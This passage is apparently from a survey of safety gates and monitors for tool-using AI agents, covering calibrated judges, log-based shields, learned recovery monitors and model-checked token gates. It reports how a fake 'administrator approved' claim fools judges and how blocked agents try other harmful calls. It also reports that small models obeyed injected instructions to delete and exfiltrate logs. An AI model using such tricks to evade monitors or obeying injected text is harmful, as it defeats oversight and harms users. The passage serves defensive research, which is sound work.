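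The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses, given the information available to the judge. Combining several judges that use the same information can't beat this limit, but extra information can lower it. To test the value of context, Ray compared 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one call of each pair, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from a tool's output, so the agent had no authority to follow it. For these pairs, a judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56.1%.

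Because a judge's errors add up over a task, Ray uses conformal prediction to choose a threshold that keeps the risk for the whole task at or below δ. For a task of H steps, the method limits the probability of missing a violation to δ/H per step. It sorts the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down, as the threshold. If that position is zero, the gate blocks every call. For a risk of 5% over 20 steps, the method needs at least 399 known violations before the gate can allow any call. The guarantee also requires future violations to be exchangeable with these examples.

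In the experiments, 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. The instructions comprised 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. With a risk limit of 5% on a single step, every judge had to block everything, because only half of the violations were used to calibrate the threshold, too few for that limit. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the user tasks. The judges scored the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so they might do better in practice.

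An attacker can also change the text that the judge reads. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose from 23% to 80%. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the guaranteed limit over H steps rises from δ to δ + Hη. With η = 0.2, the limit reaches 100% within five steps and no longer guarantees anything. This attack doesn't affect the transfer cap, because the gate calculates it from the amounts without using a judge.

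### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate, and a judge scores their calls equally well. When a gate blocks a call, one agent gives up and the other tries a different harmful call. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both agents, so the recordings can't show how often a gate will have to intervene. Ray proves that no method limited to such recordings and the judge's scores can determine the best achievable trade-off between safety and blocking.

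Ray therefore ran an agent with a gate in place. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weights language model, and faced hidden malicious instructions in 949 episodes per setting.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7B judge) | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict (3B judge) | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

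The lenient gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 episodes about office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded. This time, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that a blocked call can lead the agent into a different attack. However, the number of successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs, so random variation may explain some of the five.

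### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

Baheri and Wei account for the agent's reaction to blocking by assuming the worst case. They limit the probability that any language model behind a gate causes irreversible harm within a set number of steps. Their method needs logs of past tool calls but no information about how the model chooses its calls.

The first step is to replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Four facts give at most 16 states. Tool calls are also grouped into a limited number of types. If a call's argument matters for safety, it must be part of the type or the state. For example, deleting a file from a protected folder could be a separate type from deleting one elsewhere.

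The gate, which Baheri and Wei call a shield, is a table that lists the permitted types of call for each state. It always permits HALT. If the model proposes a forbidden call, the shield can halt the agent or prompt the model for another call.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. **The facts are sufficient.** Given the current state and the chosen call, the rest of the transcript doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. This is the *Markov property*.
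2. **Harm is permanent.** An agent that has entered an unsafe state can't leave it.
3. **Stopping is safe.** From every state that isn't yet unsafe, HALT ends the task without harm.
4. **The surroundings don't depend on the model.** The same call in the same state has the same probabilities whichever model makes it.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy, because a fact such as "the agent has deleted customer data" stays true. The third fails for the overdrawn account in the previous section, where halting the agent doesn't stop the hotel's charge. The fourth fails if a website treats different models differently.

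Engineers must also list every possible outcome of each call in each state, although they needn't know how likely the outcomes are.

### Estimating the probabilities from logs

The logs show how often each outcome followed each call. These frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance, so Baheri and Wei put a margin around them. For a given state and call, the margin is

β = √( (2/n) ln( (2^k − 2)R/δ ) )

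where n is the number of logged outcomes used, k is the number of possible outcomes, and R is the number of combinations of state and call with more than one possible outcome. The *confidence set* contains all probabilities whose differences from the logged frequencies, added up over the outcomes, are at most β. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities.

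Ordinary formulas for such margins assume a sample size fixed in advance. But in an agent's logs, earlier outcomes affect which calls the agent makes later, and therefore how often each call appears. So Baheri and Wei fix the sample size n for each combination before looking at the data, then use the first n outcomes and discard the rest. If the logs contain fewer than n outcomes, the confidence set includes every possible set of probabilities, as if there were no data.

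### One step of the calculation

Let V_k(s) be an upper limit on the probability of harm within the next k steps, starting from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no steps left, it is also 0 in every other state. The calculation then works backwards:

V_k(s) = the highest value of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. The maximum is over every call that the shield permits in s and every set of probabilities q in that call's confidence set. The calculation therefore assumes that the model makes the worst permitted call and that the probabilities are the worst ones compatible with the logs.

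Suppose the shield permits an agent to move a file, read one or halt. A move has three possible outcomes. The file may end up in the right folder, where the remaining risk is 0, or in the wrong folder, where it is 0.3. The move may instead overwrite the only copy of another file, which counts as harm, so the risk is 1. Of the first 10,000 logged moves, 9,800 went to the right folder, 200 went to the wrong one, and none overwrote anything.

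Taken at face value, these frequencies give a risk of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. With R = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is

β = √( (2/10,000) ln(6 × 10/0.05) ) = 0.0377

Shifting probability from one outcome to another changes both probabilities, so at most half of β, or 0.0188, can shift. The worst shift is from the right folder to the overwritten file, which adds 0.0188 × 1 to the risk and brings the total to about 2.5%. If reading has a limit of 1% and HALT has a limit of 0, the limit for this state is 2.5%.

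With only 1,000 logged moves in the same proportions, the limit would be 6.6%. If the logs contained too few moves to fill the sample, the limit would be 100%, and the shield would have to forbid moving files in this state unless the agent was unlikely to reach it. An incomplete list of outcomes is more dangerous. If the engineers forgot that a move can overwrite a file, the calculation would give 1.1%, and more data would reveal the mistake only if the logs included an overwrite.

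### What the theorem guarantees

Let T be the maximum number of steps in a task and s₀ the starting state. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V_T(s₀) is an upper bound on the risk for every model behind the shield. The bound holds even if the model reads the whole transcript, chooses calls at random or chooses them to cause harm.

The proof is an induction on the number of remaining steps. If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the worst case over each set is at least as bad as the truth, so the limit can't be too low at any step. The choice of shield doesn't affect whether the sets contain the true probabilities, so engineers can use the same logs to design the shield and to certify it.

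To design a shield, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every call in every state. They then forbid one call in one state at a time, preferring removals that lower the risk a lot and hinder the task little, until the risk V_T(s₀) is below a chosen limit. A solution always exists, because a shield that permits only HALT has a risk of zero.

This guarantee is weaker than the invariance theorem for a car with an exact model, which rules out leaving the safe set. The limit applies to a single task, so a limit of 5% would still allow an average of 50 harmful outcomes in 1,000 tasks. But a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions and surroundings stay the same.

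### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner without entering the 3-by-3 block in the middle. Each move had a 16% chance of going wrong. Without a shield, the worst possible controller entered the block almost every time.

A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, below the chosen limit of 10%. Its true worst-case risk was 0.9%. The true risk also stayed below the certified risk for all 200 shields built from new sets of logs, 100 at each of two sizes. Because the method is cautious, the first shield forbade 50.5% of the available combinations of state and call. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged outcomes.

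The other test used a simulated file system. The four facts were whether the agent was in the protected folder, could write files, had confirmation for the change, and had issued a destructive command. The agent's task was to get confirmation and then change a file in the protected folder. It could cause harm by gaining access before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting there. It could also cause harm by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out.

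Baheri and Wei built five shields from the logs of 4,000 episodes in which a careful scripted agent never did either. In the table, the adversary is a controller that tries to cause harm.

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversary | Calls forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
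| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The careful agent completed 99% of its tasks behind every shield. The first shield failed because it assigned zero probability to harm that wasn't in the logs. The certificate was correct for the logged agent but didn't apply to an adversary. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked the dangerous calls because the engineers had included harm in their list of outcomes and the logs had no data to limit its probability, so the method didn't discover the hazards by itself.

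Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind this shield without recalculating anything. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each run with and without randomness in its choice of words. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a file contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives results for the scripted agent and the three models without randomness.

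| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The rate of harm without the shield ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the seven controllers. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.29% on the average rate.

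The 7B model caused harm only when attacked. It followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes, and the shield blocked the deletion each time. The 3B model often tried to gain access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked the call and asked again, the model went back for the confirmation, so it completed many more tasks. The 1.5B model always started with the forbidden call, never completed the task and always halted safely.

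These are small models in a simulation with six types of call. The theorem doesn't depend on how capable a model is, so the same limit would apply to a stronger one as long as it had no other way to act.

### Are the facts sufficient?

The guarantee depends most on the first assumption. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one when the current state and call were known. They found no significant effect in any of the 160 combinations they could test on the grid, or in any of the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found an effect in 4 of 7 combinations, so the test can detect a missing fact.

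But this test can't prove that nothing is missing, because it covers only calls that occur often in the logs and goes back only one state. An agent could read a password early in a task and use it much later, and the test might not detect this.

Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small violation weakens the guarantee. Suppose the transcript can change the probabilities of the next state by at most η, adding up the differences over all outcomes. After they widen the confidence sets by η, the limit on the risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. With ten steps and η = 0.01, that is 5 percentage points.

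In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08. Chance alone could produce a difference of 0.20, so this is not evidence of a violation. But a real difference of 0.08 could raise the limit by as much as 40 percentage points over ten steps, so the test is too coarse to rule out violations large enough to matter.

### A monitor that learns to recover

When stopping isn't safe, the system needs a way to recover, and a simple gate can block recovery. Suppose two power lines are overloaded and each action can relieve only one of them. A gate that requires the next state to be safe will block both actions, so the overload continues. *SiLR* (2026) avoids this deadlock for agents that control power grids. It simulates each proposed action and checks how the action changes the overload on each line, not only whether the grid is safe afterwards.

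In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) train a monitor and a recovery policy together. As in the quadruped filter of Oh and colleagues, the monitor estimates the lowest safety margin the system will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If a proposed action would make this estimate zero or negative, the recovery policy chooses another action. One small language model serves as both monitor and recovery policy, and it learns by trial and error in a simulator.

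In a driving simulation, the model received the car's surroundings as text and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. When the recovery policy drove throughout, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5%. A policy that had the car's exact position still failed in 13.2% of runs, so some starting positions may have left no way to avoid a crash.

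The monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Still, when it supervised three other language models, more runs succeeded than with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The crash-predicting monitor raised the alarm too late for the car to recover.

In a shopping simulation, the agent had to bring a cart's total below 50 dollars before checkout by removing at most five items. Refusing to act would have left the cart over budget. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version with five. GPT-4o, without special training, also succeeded with seven. Eight carts are too few to show much about reliability.

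The trained model, like the networks of Oh and colleagues, only approximates the exact solution, so it comes with no proof. Training also requires a simulator that predicts the consequences correctly, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge many uses of agents don't have.

### Checking every state of a small model

All the guarantees for gates assume that no call can bypass the gate. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, checks this assumption on a model of the software. In Soni's system, Antahkarana, a tool runs only if it receives a single-use token that the gate issued for that specific action.

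A checking program starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible transition and tests the rules in each new state until no new states appear. The model of the token mechanism has 291 reachable states, and none of them allows an action without a token. A separate model of an agent that can use several tools at once has 273 reachable states, and in all of them tool calls need tokens, the agent stays within its budget and it can't give itself permission to write.

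Soni also tested the checker on deliberately broken versions of the models, each containing an illegal transition, to confirm that it doesn't always report success. The checker found every illegal transition and gave the shortest route to each violation. That route was four steps long in the version that let an action bypass the gate.

Within these small models, the check is a complete proof. It covers the rules that coordinate the system, but not the learned component that scores the risk of an action. The real code may differ from the model. To look for differences, Soni runs recorded traces of the software through the model. The model accepted a million artificial legal traces and rejected a trace that bypassed the gate, but such tests can't show that the code and the model always agree. A token proves only that the gate approved an action, so a harmful action that the gate wrongly approves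 still runs.

The methods can complement one another. For example, a model check can support the claim that every call passes through a shield, while logs limit the risk from calls the shield permits.

| Method | What it assumes | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gate (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | Reliable facts and no way around the gate | The agent never breaks the rule | Duties the agent must eventually fulfil, and harm that the rule omits |
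| Calibrated judge (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | Future violations resemble the examples, and attackers can't mislead the judge | A limit on the average probability of missing a violation during a task | How many harmless calls the gate blocks |
| Shield from logs (Baheri and Wei) | Sufficient facts, a complete list of outcomes, safe stopping, and surroundings that treat all models alike | With chosen confidence, a limit on the probability of harm per task for any model | Whether the facts are sufficient |
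| Learned monitor with recovery (Pandya and colleagues) | A realistic simulator | Nothing about the trained model, only measured success rates | Errors of the monitor and the recovery policy |
| Exhaustive check (Soni) | The code behaves like the model | No reachable state of the model breaks the rules | Larger systems, learned components, and harmful actions that the gate approves |
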